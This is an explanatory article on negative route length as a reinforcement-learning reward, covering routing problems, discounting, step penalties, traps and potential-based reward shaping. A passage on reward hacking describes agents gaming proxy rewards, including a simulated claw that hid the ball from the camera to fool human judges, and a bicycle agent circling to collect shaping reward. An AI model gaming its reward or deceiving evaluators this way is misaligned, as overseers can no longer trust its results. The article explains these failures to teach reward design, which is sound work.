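# Negative route length as a reward in reinforcement learning, and how it can go wrong

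## Routes, rewards and what a reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. When the task is to find a route, engineers usually set the reward to the negative of the route's length. A 7 km route gets −7 and a 9 km route gets −9, so the program increases its reward by finding shorter routes.

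Under the right conditions, negative route length is exactly the reward a planner needs, but people seldom want a short route for its own sake. They want, for example, a parcel to arrive on time without anyone getting hurt, and length is the part of this that is easy to measure.

### Three routing problems

A road map can be represented as a graph, in which junctions are points, the stretches of road between them are edges, and each edge has a length. The shortest path problem is to find the route between two points, such as a depot and a customer's door, with the smallest total length. Computers can solve it exactly and quickly. The textbook method, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outwards from the start and fixes the shortest distance to each junction, nearest first. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025)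 gives an algorithm with a better guaranteed running time than Dijkstra's on sparse graphs, meaning maps with few roads for their number of junctions.

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) replaces the single destination with a list of places to visit once each, returning to the start by the shortest possible tour. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a round trip of about 178 days on foot. The number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, yet a computation that ran from December 2024 to March 2025 proved that no reordering of the stops would save even one second. The TSP is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is guaranteed to find the best tour for every list without the computing time growing explosively as lists get longer. Clever methods can still solve particular lists, even enormous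 ones.

The vehicle routing problem (VRP) adds a depot and a fleet to the task. The goal is to find routes with the shortest total length by which one or more vehicles serve all the customers. George Dantzig and John Ramser introduced it in 1959 in *The Truck Dispatching Problem*, where petrol trucks leave a bulk terminal to supply a large number of service stations. The planner must assign stations to trucks so that every station gets what it ordered and the fleet drives the fewest total miles. In the common version, which *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full, each truck has a limited capacity and exactly one truck visits each customer. If there is only one truck and it can carry everything, the VRP becomes the TSP, so the VRP is NP-hard too. This difficulty is one reason for the interest in neural routing solvers, which are neural networks that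 learn rules for building or improving routes.

In all three problems, "length" means the sum of the numbers on a route's edges. These numbers may be kilometres, minutes (as for the Korean bars) or money.

### A van that learns

Suppose a delivery van has one parcel to deliver and can take either of two routes to the customer. It can drive 3 km to a bridge and then 4 km on the far side, or 2 km to a roundabout and then 7 km along a ring road. The terms below come from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, whose chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the basic model.

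The agent is the part that makes decisions, here the van's route planner. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, including the roads, the engine and the calculation of the reward.

A state is the situation on which the agent bases its next choice. The van's position is enough when there is one parcel, but not when there are twenty, because the best turn at a junction then depends on which parcels are still in the back. The state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. An action is a choice open to the agent in that state, such as which road to take out of the depot. The policy is a rule that gives the next action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is often a neural network.

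An episode is one complete attempt, from the depot until the environment ends it, and the return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects during the episode. Training raises the return, so each reward matters only as part of that sum. For example, the van's first reward is −3 if it drives to the bridge and −2 if it drives to the roundabout. A policy that chose the better immediate reward would take the ring road and finish with a return of −9, when −7 was available.

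In the simplest methods, the agent learns this without a map by making many trips and averaging the returns that followed each choice in each state. The average after "bridge" settles at −7 and the average after "roundabout" at −9, so the policy switches to the bridge. A table of averages is enough for a small town. When there are too many states to list, a neural network estimates the averages or outputs the choice directly.

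The discount factor, gamma (γ), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies each later reward once per step of delay, so the second reward is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, and at γ = 1 it counts all rewards in full. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never stop. Sutton and Barto allow γ = 1 when every episode ends, as a delivery does.

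The choice of γ can change which route the van prefers. With discounting, the bridge route is worth −3 − 4γ and the ring road −2 − 7γ, so the longer route is worth more for any γ below one third. Much milder discounting can have the same effect if the map divides its roads unevenly. If the 7 km route is a single unbroken road and the 9 km route is made up of nine 1 km streets, then at γ = 0.9 the short route is worth −7, while the long one is worth −(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁸), or about −6.13. The van would drive the extra 2 km because the map divides that route into more segments.

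### Why the reward is negative

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise. Route planners want to minimise. Reversing the sign of the length turns one task into the other, and the proof takes three lines. Let a route pass through the points $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_T$, and let $d(v_t, v_{t+1})$ be the length of the edge between two successive points. The length reward for driving that edge is

$$R_{t+1} = -d(v_t, v_{t+1}).$$

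With γ = 1, the return $G$ is the plain sum of these rewards:

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T = -\big[d(v_0,v_1) + d(v_1,v_2) + \dots + d(v_{T-1},v_T)\big] = -L,$$

where $L$ is the length of the whole route. One route therefore has a higher return than another exactly when it is shorter. The bridge route earns −3 and then −4, which makes −7. The ring road earns −2 and then −7, which makes −9. The highest return and the shortest route are the same thing.

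This sum is the same whether the environment gives a negative reward for each edge as the van drives it or a single reward at the end. Ba and colleagues describe the second arrangement for neural routing solvers, which build a tour stop by stop and receive its negative length once the tour is complete. In practice, though, a single reward for a hundred decisions doesn't show which of them was the mistake, and Ba and colleagues list such sparse rewards among the weaknesses of the approach.

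The result also holds for policies that choose at random and for problems that vary from day to day, because the average return is then minus the average length. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) define the training task for *MixRoute*, a recent neural routing solver, as finding the policy with the lowest expected cost, such as tour length, over problems drawn from a chosen distribution. The best policy is therefore the one that does best on average over the training problems, and it can still do badly on a town unlike the ones it trained on.

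Other formulas, such as the reciprocal 1/L, would also rank a 7 km route above a 9 km one. But the reciprocal can't be split into a reward for each edge, as the negative length can. If the 7 km route consists of a 3 km edge and a 4 km edge, 1/7 is not 1/3 plus 1/4. A related score is the step penalty, a fixed or distance-based amount subtracted for every move. Sutton and Barto use a fixed penalty in two examples, where a robot in a maze receives −1 per time step until it escapes and a golfer receives −1 per stroke until the ball is in the hole. With a fixed penalty of −1, the return is minus the number of moves, which equals minus the distance only if all moves are equally long.

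### What the length stands for

The proof does not establish whether a short route is what anybody wanted. Sutton and Barto say that because the agent will maximise its reward, the designer must choose a reward that the agent can maximise only by doing the job. In their example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture many of them and still lose the game.

The true objective is what the people concerned want from the route, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula. A proxy reward is a measurable reward the designer uses in its place. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives much the same definition in brief, in which the agent does well by the proxy and poorly by the true reward.

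Despite its name, reward hacking requires no cunning, only a search process that keeps whatever scores well. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the outcome as behaviour that is "mathematically optimal but practically wrong". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) includes the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) retells an example in which people were supposed to reward a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera so that it looked like a grasp, and the human judges rewarded it.

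A bad route can also result from too little training, which is different from reward hacking. A van that takes the ring road because it has rarely tried the bridge in training scores poorly on both the proxy reward and the intended goal, and more training will probably fix it. With reward hacking, the proxy score is excellent, and more training may make the problem worse.

Saying that the true objective has fallen also requires a baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as the way people already drive. If optimising the proxy leaves the true objective worse than it was under the base policy, the designer might as well have kept the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, the proxy is average speed, and the trained vehicles block a motorway on-ramp. Cars on the motorway then flow freely while cars on the ramp stand still, so the average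 speed rises, but the true reward falls below that of typical human driving. For the delivery van, the natural baseline is the routes the drivers chose before they had the software.

### How a correct proof gives a wrong route

The route with the highest return is also the shortest if the edge lengths are correct. This equivalence is useful to a planner only if length accounts for everything that matters and every episode being compared completes the task. Each of these three conditions can fail separately, and the failures need different fixes.

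**The length is measured wrongly.** The team describes the Korean tour as optimal "when measured with the OSRM times". OSRM is an open-source program that estimates travel times from map data, and the team used it to fill a table of 3,361,795,003 times, one for each pair of bars. The proof applies only to that table. If the tour uses a footpath that is in the data but does not exist, it is still optimal for the table, but nobody can walk it. Likewise, if the van's bridge closed last week and the simulator still has it open, −7 is the return for a trip that nobody can make. The shortest route may still be the right goal in these cases, but the edge lengths are wrong, and fixing them takes better data or a better simulator.

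**The length omits something that matters.** Suppose the bridge is open and the map is perfect, but the road beyond the bridge passes a school at the end of the school day. The reward counts only kilometres, so the route over the bridge still scores 2 higher. Leaving things out of a reward is not always harmful, as Skalse and colleagues show with a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it may neglect the kitchen, but a higher score never means a less clean house. If it earns a point for the attic alone, a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are safe when all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that the reward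 includes.

Length does badly by that standard. Routes can differ in length by very little, and saving 50 metres raises the return just as surely as saving 5 km. Almost anything that a planner leaves out, such as a missed appointment or a near miss with a cyclist, matters more than 50 metres. The omission does no harm if the shortest route also happens to be quiet and punctual. Otherwise, the designer has to add the missing consideration to the reward or forbid the routes that violate it.

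**The rules let an episode end without the job being done.** A length reward gives no reward for delivering the parcel and subtracts for every kilometre driven, so the highest possible return is 0, which the agent gets by staying at the depot. This cannot happen in the TSP or the VRP as long as the solver obeys the problem definition, because a tour that skips a customer is not a solution. A driving simulator has only a rule for when to stop. If the episode ends when the van crashes, a crash after 1 km earns −1, while a safe delivery after 7 km earns −7. This problem can arise even if the distances are accurate and the planner wants only a short completed trip. It arises because the reward is used to compare completed trips with abandoned ones, and the designer can remove it by changing what ends an episode or the penalty for ending one early.

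The history of the length reward covers these failures in roughly the order researchers encountered them. It starts with proofs from the 1990s about when a penalty per step brings an agent to its goal, then turns to the neural solvers that from 2016 used tour length as their whole reward. It then covers simulators with false short cuts, attempts to express harm in kilometres, and the remedies researchers had tried by 2026.

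## When charging for each step makes an agent reach its goal, 1991 to 2002

The obvious way to get the van out of the depot is to penalize every step, including the steps spent standing still. Between 1991 and 2002, researchers worked out that such a penalty is enough to bring an agent to its goal under two conditions, which are easy to check on a road map. The guarantee is lost when the agent discounts later rewards, as most agents do.

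### Policies that arrive

The stochastic shortest path problem adds chance to the shortest path problem. Choosing a road determines only the probabilities of where the van will be next, because a level crossing may be shut or a street flooded. The aim is to reach the destination at the lowest expected total cost, where a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Eaton and Zadeh posed the problem in 1962 as one of pursuit, in which a chaser must intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991), Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave the problem its present name and proved the results this section starts from.

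A policy is proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every starting point, and improper otherwise. A proper policy can still take arbitrarily long to arrive. For example, if a crossing is open half the time, a van that keeps trying it may fail any number of times in a row, but the probability that it never gets across is zero. A policy is improper if it leaves the van circling a roundabout forever, even if this happens from only one starting street.

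The theorem needs two conditions:

1. At least one proper policy exists.
2. Every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting point.

A further condition, a technical one, holds automatically when the agent has finitely many choices. On a map with no randomness, the first condition means that every junction has some route to the destination, and the second means that every loop that avoids the destination has positive total length. Single edges may still have negative length, which earlier versions of the theory did not allow.

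Under these conditions, some proper policy is optimal. An improper policy costs infinitely much from somewhere and a proper one never does, so the cheapest policy from all starting points is one that arrives. The theorem also covers how to find it. Let $J(i)$ be the lowest expected cost of getting from junction $i$ to the destination, $c(i,u)$ the cost of choosing road $u$ there, and $p_{ij}(u)$ the probability that this choice leads to junction $j$. Then

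$$J(i) = \min_u \Big[ c(i,u) + \sum_j p_{ij}(u)\, J(j) \Big],$$

with $J = 0$ at the destination. This is Bellman's equation. For the delivery van at the depot, it compares 3 + 4 over the bridge with 2 + 7 by the ring road and gives 7.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that the equation has exactly one solution and that value iteration finds it. Value iteration starts with any guess for each junction, calculates the right-hand side from these guesses, uses the results as new guesses and repeats. Having only one solution matters because many learning methods adjust their estimates until they satisfy this equation. If it had several solutions, an agent could settle on a wrong one and no further experience would correct it.

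### A loop that costs nothing

*Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) gives the smallest example of how this fails. A van at a junction can either drive round a loop back to the junction, at cost $a$, or take the exit to its destination, at cost $b$. Bellman's equation for the total cost $J$ from the junction is $J = \min(a + J,\; b)$. Suppose $b = 5$.

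If the loop has length 1, the only solution is 5. Value iteration from a guess of 0 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and stays there. The loop appears shorter than the exit at first, but each round adds 1 to its estimated length until the exit is at least as short.

If the loop has length 0, the equation reads $J = \min(J, 5)$, and every number up to 5 solves it. Applying the equation repeatedly leaves a starting guess of 0 or 3 unchanged and lowers a guess of 9 to 5. The policy with the shortest total length is now to circle forever, which adds up to 0. The van at the depot has the same problem, because waiting is a loop of zero kilometres.

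If the loop has a length of −1, each round adds 1 to the agent's reward, so the total reward can grow without limit. No road has a negative length, but a designer who adds rewards for progress can create such a loop by accident.

A loop with zero reward can give Bellman's equation more than one solution, even when reaching the destination is clearly best. In an example by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, an agent can move back and forth between two states for zero reward, and from one of them it can move to the destination for a reward of 1. The correct estimate of the return is 1 in both states, but an estimate of 50 in both also satisfies the equation, because the agent can always move to the other state, where the estimate is also 50. The example has a goal reward but no step penalty or discounting, so the 1991 theorem does not cover it.

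Bertsekas and Yu show that part of the theorem still holds for problems with zero-cost loops. If value iteration starts from guesses at or above the cost of the best proper policy, it converges to that cost, as it did from the guess of 9 above. In their analysis, they add a small amount to the cost of each step, which distinguishes improper policies from proper ones by making their cost infinite. A designer can do the same by penalising minutes as well as kilometres.

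### Learning when a step is free

So far, the agent knew the probabilities of each move's outcomes. An agent that has to estimate them from experience needs more data as its smallest step penalty shrinks. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) gives a number of samples that is enough when the learner has a simulator that returns a random outcome for any move in any state. If every step has a penalty, this number grows as 1/ε², where ε is the amount by which the learned policy's expected total penalty may exceed the lowest possible. It also grows as the smallest penalty shrinks.

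If the smallest cost is zero, the lowest-cost policy may never reach the goal. The algorithm therefore treats every cost as at least a small positive amount, and the guarantee compares its result only with policies whose expected travel time is within a chosen multiple of the fastest possible. The bound then grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by eight instead of four.

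Those are upper bounds, and a better algorithm might have beaten them. But *Reaching Goals is Hard* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2022) proved that when the smallest cost is zero, there are problems that no algorithm can reliably learn from any finite number of samples. Its example fits a van at a toll bridge, which can pay 0.5 to cross or wait for free. Suppose the simulator has returned a million waits and nothing has happened. That result is equally compatible with a one-in-a-million chance per wait that the barrier opens for free, which would make waiting better by 0.5, and with the same chance that the police send the van on a detour costing 1, which would make paying better by 0.5. If more samples also showed nothing, the undetected event would have to be rarer, but its rarity wouldn't change the expected total cost of waiting, because each wait is free.

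A small penalty for each wait solves this problem. If the penalty is 0.01, waiting for a one-in-a-million event adds up to an average penalty of 10,000, so paying the toll is right in both cases. Chen and colleagues show that the number of samples needed is also finite if the learner knows in advance an upper limit on how long the best policy takes to reach the goal.

Work on methods that learn without discounting continues. Tabular Q-learning, which the next part explains, has a convergence proof under the two 1991 conditions. In *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, Guin and Bhatnagar (2025) added proofs for actor-critic methods, in which a critic estimates the cost of reaching the goal from each state and an actor holds the preferences among moves. They proved convergence for the usual version, in which the critic changes faster than the actor,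 for one with the speeds reversed, and for one that uses approximating functions instead of tables. In their experiments the tabular methods did better than Q-learning. But they assumed in the proofs that every policy is proper, which excludes any town with a roundabout the van could circle forever. A route planner would need the results to hold under the weaker 1991 conditions, and they state that the results can be extended to those conditions.

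### Why untried moves look good

An agent must find the destination before it can learn the best policy, and a penalty for each step helps with that search too. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis, keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every move $a$ in every state $s$. This number estimates the return from making that move and then continuing as well as possible. An agent with no prior knowledge can start with every estimate at zero.

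Earlier researchers had concluded that such an agent might need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the map. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that simply penalising the agent for every action makes the growth polynomial instead.

An earlier paper by Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), contains a layout on which one can follow the mechanism by hand. Picture it as a corridor of six rooms with the goal in room 6. Room 1 has a single door, to room 2. Rooms 2 to 5 have two doors each, one leading forward and one leading all the way back to room 1. The agent always takes the door with the highest value, and when two doors tie it has the bad luck to choose the one leading back. After each move it receives −1 and replaces the value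 of the door it used with

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow -1 + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the room it has reached. Take γ = 1.

The agent goes from room 1 to room 2, and the value of the door it used drops from 0 to −1. Both doors in room 2 have a value of 0, and the agent takes the one leading back. That door's new value is −2, which is −1 for the move plus −1 for the best door in room 1. The agent walks forward again. The doors in room 2 now have values of −2 and 0, so it takes the untried one. The same thing happens in room 3. The agent makes one trip back to the start, after which the door back has a negative value and the forward door is still at 0.

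The agent reaches room 6 after 21 moves. It repeats a mistake only once, near the end, when the values of both doors in room 2 have fallen to −2 and, with the two tied, it goes back again. An agent that draws a map as it explores, and uses it to return to the next untried door, needs only two fewer moves.

If the agent instead receives a reward of 1 for entering room 6 and no step cost, every move earns 0 until it first gets there. Every update then replaces a 0 with another 0, so all doors stay tied. An agent that breaks ties by going backwards moves between rooms 1 and 2 forever. If it breaks ties at random, it has to choose the forward door four times in a row, which takes 46 moves on average. Each extra room roughly doubles that average, which reaches about 3.2 billion moves with 32 rooms. With the step cost, the worst-case number of moves grows only with the cube of the number of rooms,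 so doubling the number of rooms multiplies it by about eight. Koenig and Simmons also show that no method that starts without a map can improve on cubic growth in the worst case over all maps.

The step cost works here because every real route has a negative return, so an untried move, still at its initial value of 0, looks better than anything the agent has tried. Koenig and Simmons found that changing the initial values can have the same effect. For instance, with a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, every value in the table can start at 1. Trying a door then lowers its value to 0.9, which makes untried doors, still valued at 1, look better.

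A length reward produces this optimism automatically if the agent keeps its estimates in a table that starts at zero. Updating one entry doesn't change the others, so the estimates for untried roads stay at zero. In a neural network, an update for one road also shifts the estimates for similar roads, including untried ones, so the cubic bound doesn't apply.

### What discounting does to a trap

In the corridor, a wrong door at worst sends the agent back to the start, and Koenig and Simmons assume in general that the agent can get from any state to any other. But real robots encounter traps, such as staircases and steep slopes, that they can enter and never leave. In *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, Koenig and Liu (2000) studied such traps in tasks where reaching the goal matters most and travel time comes second. They compared step costs with goal rewards and found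 that with an undiscounted step cost, the best plan is certain to reach the goal whenever any plan is. Neither a discounted step cost nor a discounted goal reward guarantees this.

Suppose a robot has two ways to its goal. The safe route always takes 100 steps. The short cut takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability $p$; otherwise the robot falls into a trap, where it pays the step cost forever. With a cost of 1 per step, the discounted return of a trip of $k$ steps is

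$$-(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99 the safe route returns −63.4, a successful short cut −9.6, and an eternity in the trap −100. If the short cut succeeds half the time, its average return is −54.8, which is better than −63.4. A robot that maximises its return therefore accepts an even chance of never arriving in order to save 90 steps. The general rule follows from setting the two average returns equal. The short cut wins whenever

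$$p > \frac{\gamma^{100}}{\gamma^{10}} = \gamma^{90},$$

which is about 0.40. A discounted goal reward gives the same threshold, because it pays $\gamma^{100}$ for the safe route (give or take one factor of γ on both sides) and $p\,\gamma^{10}$ for the short cut.

Without discounting, the safe route returns −100. The short cut returns −10 if it succeeds and minus infinity if it fails, so its average return is minus infinity if there is any chance of failure. This meets the second 1991 condition, which requires a return of minus infinity for any policy that might never reach the goal.

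Discounting removes that condition by limiting how low the return can be. With a reward of −1 per step, no return is lower than −1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, being stuck forever is only about one and a half times as bad as a safe trip of 100 steps. Raising γ makes the robot more careful, but at any value below 1 it will still accept some risks.

| γ | Lowest possible return | The robot takes the short cut if its chance of arriving exceeds |
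|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −10 | 0.008% |
| 0.99 | −100 | 40% |
| 0.999 | −1,000 | 91% |
| 0.9999 | −10,000 | 99.1% |
| 1 | none | only if arrival is certain |

Tarbouriech and colleagues point out an equivalence that explains the table. Any discounted problem is the same as an undiscounted one in which the episode has a probability 1 − γ of ending at every step. At γ = 0.99, the robot therefore plans as if it had a 1 per cent chance of escaping the trap at each step. Every policy becomes proper, because this ending counts as getting home, and even a robot at the bottom of the stairs reaches it after 100 steps on average.

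Koenig and Liu instead describe discounting as making an agent willing to gamble on its travel time. A goal reward of 1 is worth $\gamma^T$ to an agent that arrives after $T$ steps. Because this curve is convex, the agent prefers a variable arrival time to a certain one with the same average. At γ = 0.99, a certain arrival after 100 steps is worth 0.37, while an equal chance of arriving after 10 or 190 steps is worth 0.53. In their terms, the agent is optimistic in the face of uncertainty, and a trap is an extreme case of a long delay.

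Deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy or the estimates, nearly always discounts, partly for stability. With γ below 1, each round of value iteration reduces the largest error in the estimates to at most γ times its previous size. Without discounting, the error need not shrink at every round, as Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show with an example that satisfies both of their conditions. But a deep network trained on route length with a discount is not guaranteed to prefer routes that arrive. The longer the trip, the smaller the difference in return between arriving and never arriving. At γ = 0.99, arriving after 500 steps returns −99.3 and never arriving returns −100, and noise in the network's estimates can easily hide a difference that small.

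Setting γ to 1 and cutting episodes off after a fixed number of steps, as many simulators do, brings back a milder form of the same problem. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the trap gives a return of −1,000 instead of negative infinity, and the short cut has the higher expected return if it succeeds more than 91 per cent of the time. The theorem also covers only traps in which the agent keeps receiving a negative reward for each step, not crashes that end the episode.

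Koenig and Liu propose a remedy called Selective State-Deletion, which removes the trapping effect. In the example, if the planner can't consider the short cut, discounting can only choose among routes that reach the goal. Someone who can't change the training can at least count arrivals separately from the return, since a robot that takes a short cut with a 50 per cent chance of success will have a better average return than one that always arrives.

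### When no route is certain

The guarantee applies only if some policy is sure to reach the goal. In a snowstorm, every road to a village may have some chance of stranding the van for good. Every policy then has an infinite expected undiscounted penalty, so the step penalty no longer distinguishes a nearly safe road from a nearly hopeless one.

*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) proposed splitting the objective in two. The planner first finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then picks the one among them with the lowest average cost, counting only the trips that arrive. Both quantities are always finite.

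The paper gives an example with three policies. Two reach the goal with probability 0.95, at expected costs of 1.1 and 2.1. The third reaches it with probability 0.05, but its first move earns a reward of 1 and the dead end has no cost, so its expected cost is −0.9. The ordinary criterion, minimising expected cost, selects this third policy, which fails 19 times out of 20. The two-stage rule eliminates it at the first stage, then selects the lower-cost policy of the other two, whose successful trips cost about 1.05 on average. If the dead end cost 1 per step, all three expected costs would be infinite, but the two-stage rule would still select the same policy. Discounting makes the costs finite again, but in the paper's experiments it did not reliably find the policies that the two-stage rule selects.

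The two-stage rule would send the van on a 1,000 km detour to raise its chance of arriving from 95 to 95.1 per cent, which few delivery firms would accept. The alternative is to give failure a finite penalty, such as the cost of a tow truck. If the penalty equals that of 500 steps, the robot in the earlier example takes the short cut when its chance of arriving is above 82 per cent. If it equals that of 10,000 steps, the chance must be above 99.1 per cent. With a high enough penalty, the agent makes the same choices as under the two-stage rule. A lower penalty allows some risk in exchange for a shorter route, and the designer has to decide how much.

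## Rewards for progress and agents that go in circles, 1998 to 2024

Under a step penalty, the best policy is to reach the destination, but an agent that has never reached it has very little to learn from. Suppose a simulator subtracts 1 for each step and ends any trip that reaches 1,000 steps. A van that got within a street of the customer's door and a van that drove off in the other direction both finish with −1,000. If the agent keeps its estimates in a small table, the penalty still steers it towards moves it hasn't tried, but a neural network controlling a robot arm learns almost nothing until a random movement reaches the target.

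Designers therefore often add rewards for getting nearer the goal, which is the most common form of reward shaping. They call a reward dense if it varies from step to step and sparse if nearly every step earns the same. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes distance-based rewards as a reasonable answer to sparse ones, but warns that they can bias the agent towards a poor strategy. The best-known example is an agent learning to ride a bicycle.

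### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, close to where it had started. It spent about half of each lap getting nearer to the goal, which earned a reward, and the rest getting further away, which carried no penalty.

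A simplified version shows when this happens. Let a step nearer to the goal earn 1, a step away earn 0, and every step cost $c$. One step away and one step back then earn

$$(0 - c) + (1 - c) = 1 - 2c.$$

Each loop earns a positive reward whenever $c$ is below 0.5. With $c = 0.1$ and the goal ten steps away, riding straight to the goal earns 9. Each loop earns 0.8, so after twelve loops the agent has earned 9.6, is still ten steps from the goal, and can keep looping.

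A large goal reward does not solve the problem. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −1 for every step and an extra 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so a hundred such pairs are worth as much as the goal, and the agent can still collect the goal reward afterwards. Discounting makes the value of circling finite. In the simplified version with $c = 0.1$ and γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth about 40, and a goal reward above 39 is enough to make the agent finish. But at γ = 0.999 the goal reward would have to be about ten times as large.

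### Rewards that cancel round a loop

The bicycle's reward was lopsided, because the agent gained by approaching and lost nothing by retreating. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what a safe version looks like. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be minus the remaining distance. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns, on top of its ordinary reward,

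$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With γ = 1, this is the change in potential. The agent earns 1 for a step nearer the goal and now loses 1 for a step away, so these rewards cancel over a loop and only the step penalties remain.

The same cancellation works over a whole trip. If the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends survive:

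$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

With γ = 1, any trip that ends where it began has a sum of zero, whatever its shape.

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. The proof, which Klassen goes through line by line, starts from Bellman's equation for $Q(s,a)$, here the true best return after a move and not the agent's estimate of it. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and regrouping the terms gives Bellman's equation for the shaped problem, so

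$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The amount subtracted depends on the junction, not on the road the van takes from it, so the value of every option at a junction shifts by the same amount and the best option stays the best. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

Shaping corrects the van's immediate rewards at the depot. The original rewards, −3 for driving to the bridge and −2 for driving to the roundabout, favoured the longer route. Let the potential be minus the remaining distance, which is −7 at the depot, −4 at the bridge and −7 at the roundabout. With γ = 1, the shaped reward is −3 − 4 + 7 = 0 for the bridge and −2 − 7 + 7 = −2 for the roundabout. The shaped rewards favour the shorter route and differ by 2, as do the full returns of −7 and −9.

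Ideally, the potential equals the best achievable return from every state. A designer who already knew those returns would have nothing left to learn, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested one agent on a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another test, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. A potential based only on distance to the goal would have drawn it past the flags, so theirs also took account of how many flags it had collected. Similarly, the potential for a van with several parcels to deliver needs to take account of how many it has delivered.

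Ng and colleagues also proved that the formula is necessary. Any change to the original reward other than this formula or rescaling can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns which policy is best, but an agent may still take a long time to find that policy. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the customer's house, a van can drive to the river bank opposite the house, where every road to the bridge first takes it further away. The route over the bridge is still optimal, but the agent has to go through a run of negative rewards before it learns this.

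In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora explains that an agent starting with the potentials as its initial estimates makes the same updates throughout learning as one that starts without them and receives the shaping rewards. In tabular methods, potential-based shaping therefore amounts to a better first guess. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the usefulness of shaping depends on the other initial estimates and the task's own rewards, and that a simple shift of the potential can make shaping more useful without changing the preferences the potential encodes.

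With discounting, a shift could matter. Suppose a van is 10 km from its destination, with a potential of −10 and γ = 0.99. If it stands still, the shaping reward is 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step. Waiting forever and arriving both give a discounted total of 10, so the van gains nothing in the long run by waiting. But an agent early in training hasn't learned this yet, and it receives a small positive reward for doing nothing.

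### Failing close to the goal

The sum for a whole trip includes the potential of the last state, $\Phi(s_N)$. If every episode ends at the customer's door, that term is the same for all trips of equal length. Many simulators also end an episode when the van crashes or runs out of time, and then the agent can influence the final potential.

Suppose the true reward is 10 for a delivery and 0 for anything else, with γ = 1, and the potential rises from 0 at the depot to 6 at a point 1 km from the door. A van that returns to the depot without delivering gets 0, while one that crashes 1 km from the door gets 6, though neither has delivered anything. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a case in which the error reverses the best choice. One ending has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From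 a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the first ending has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

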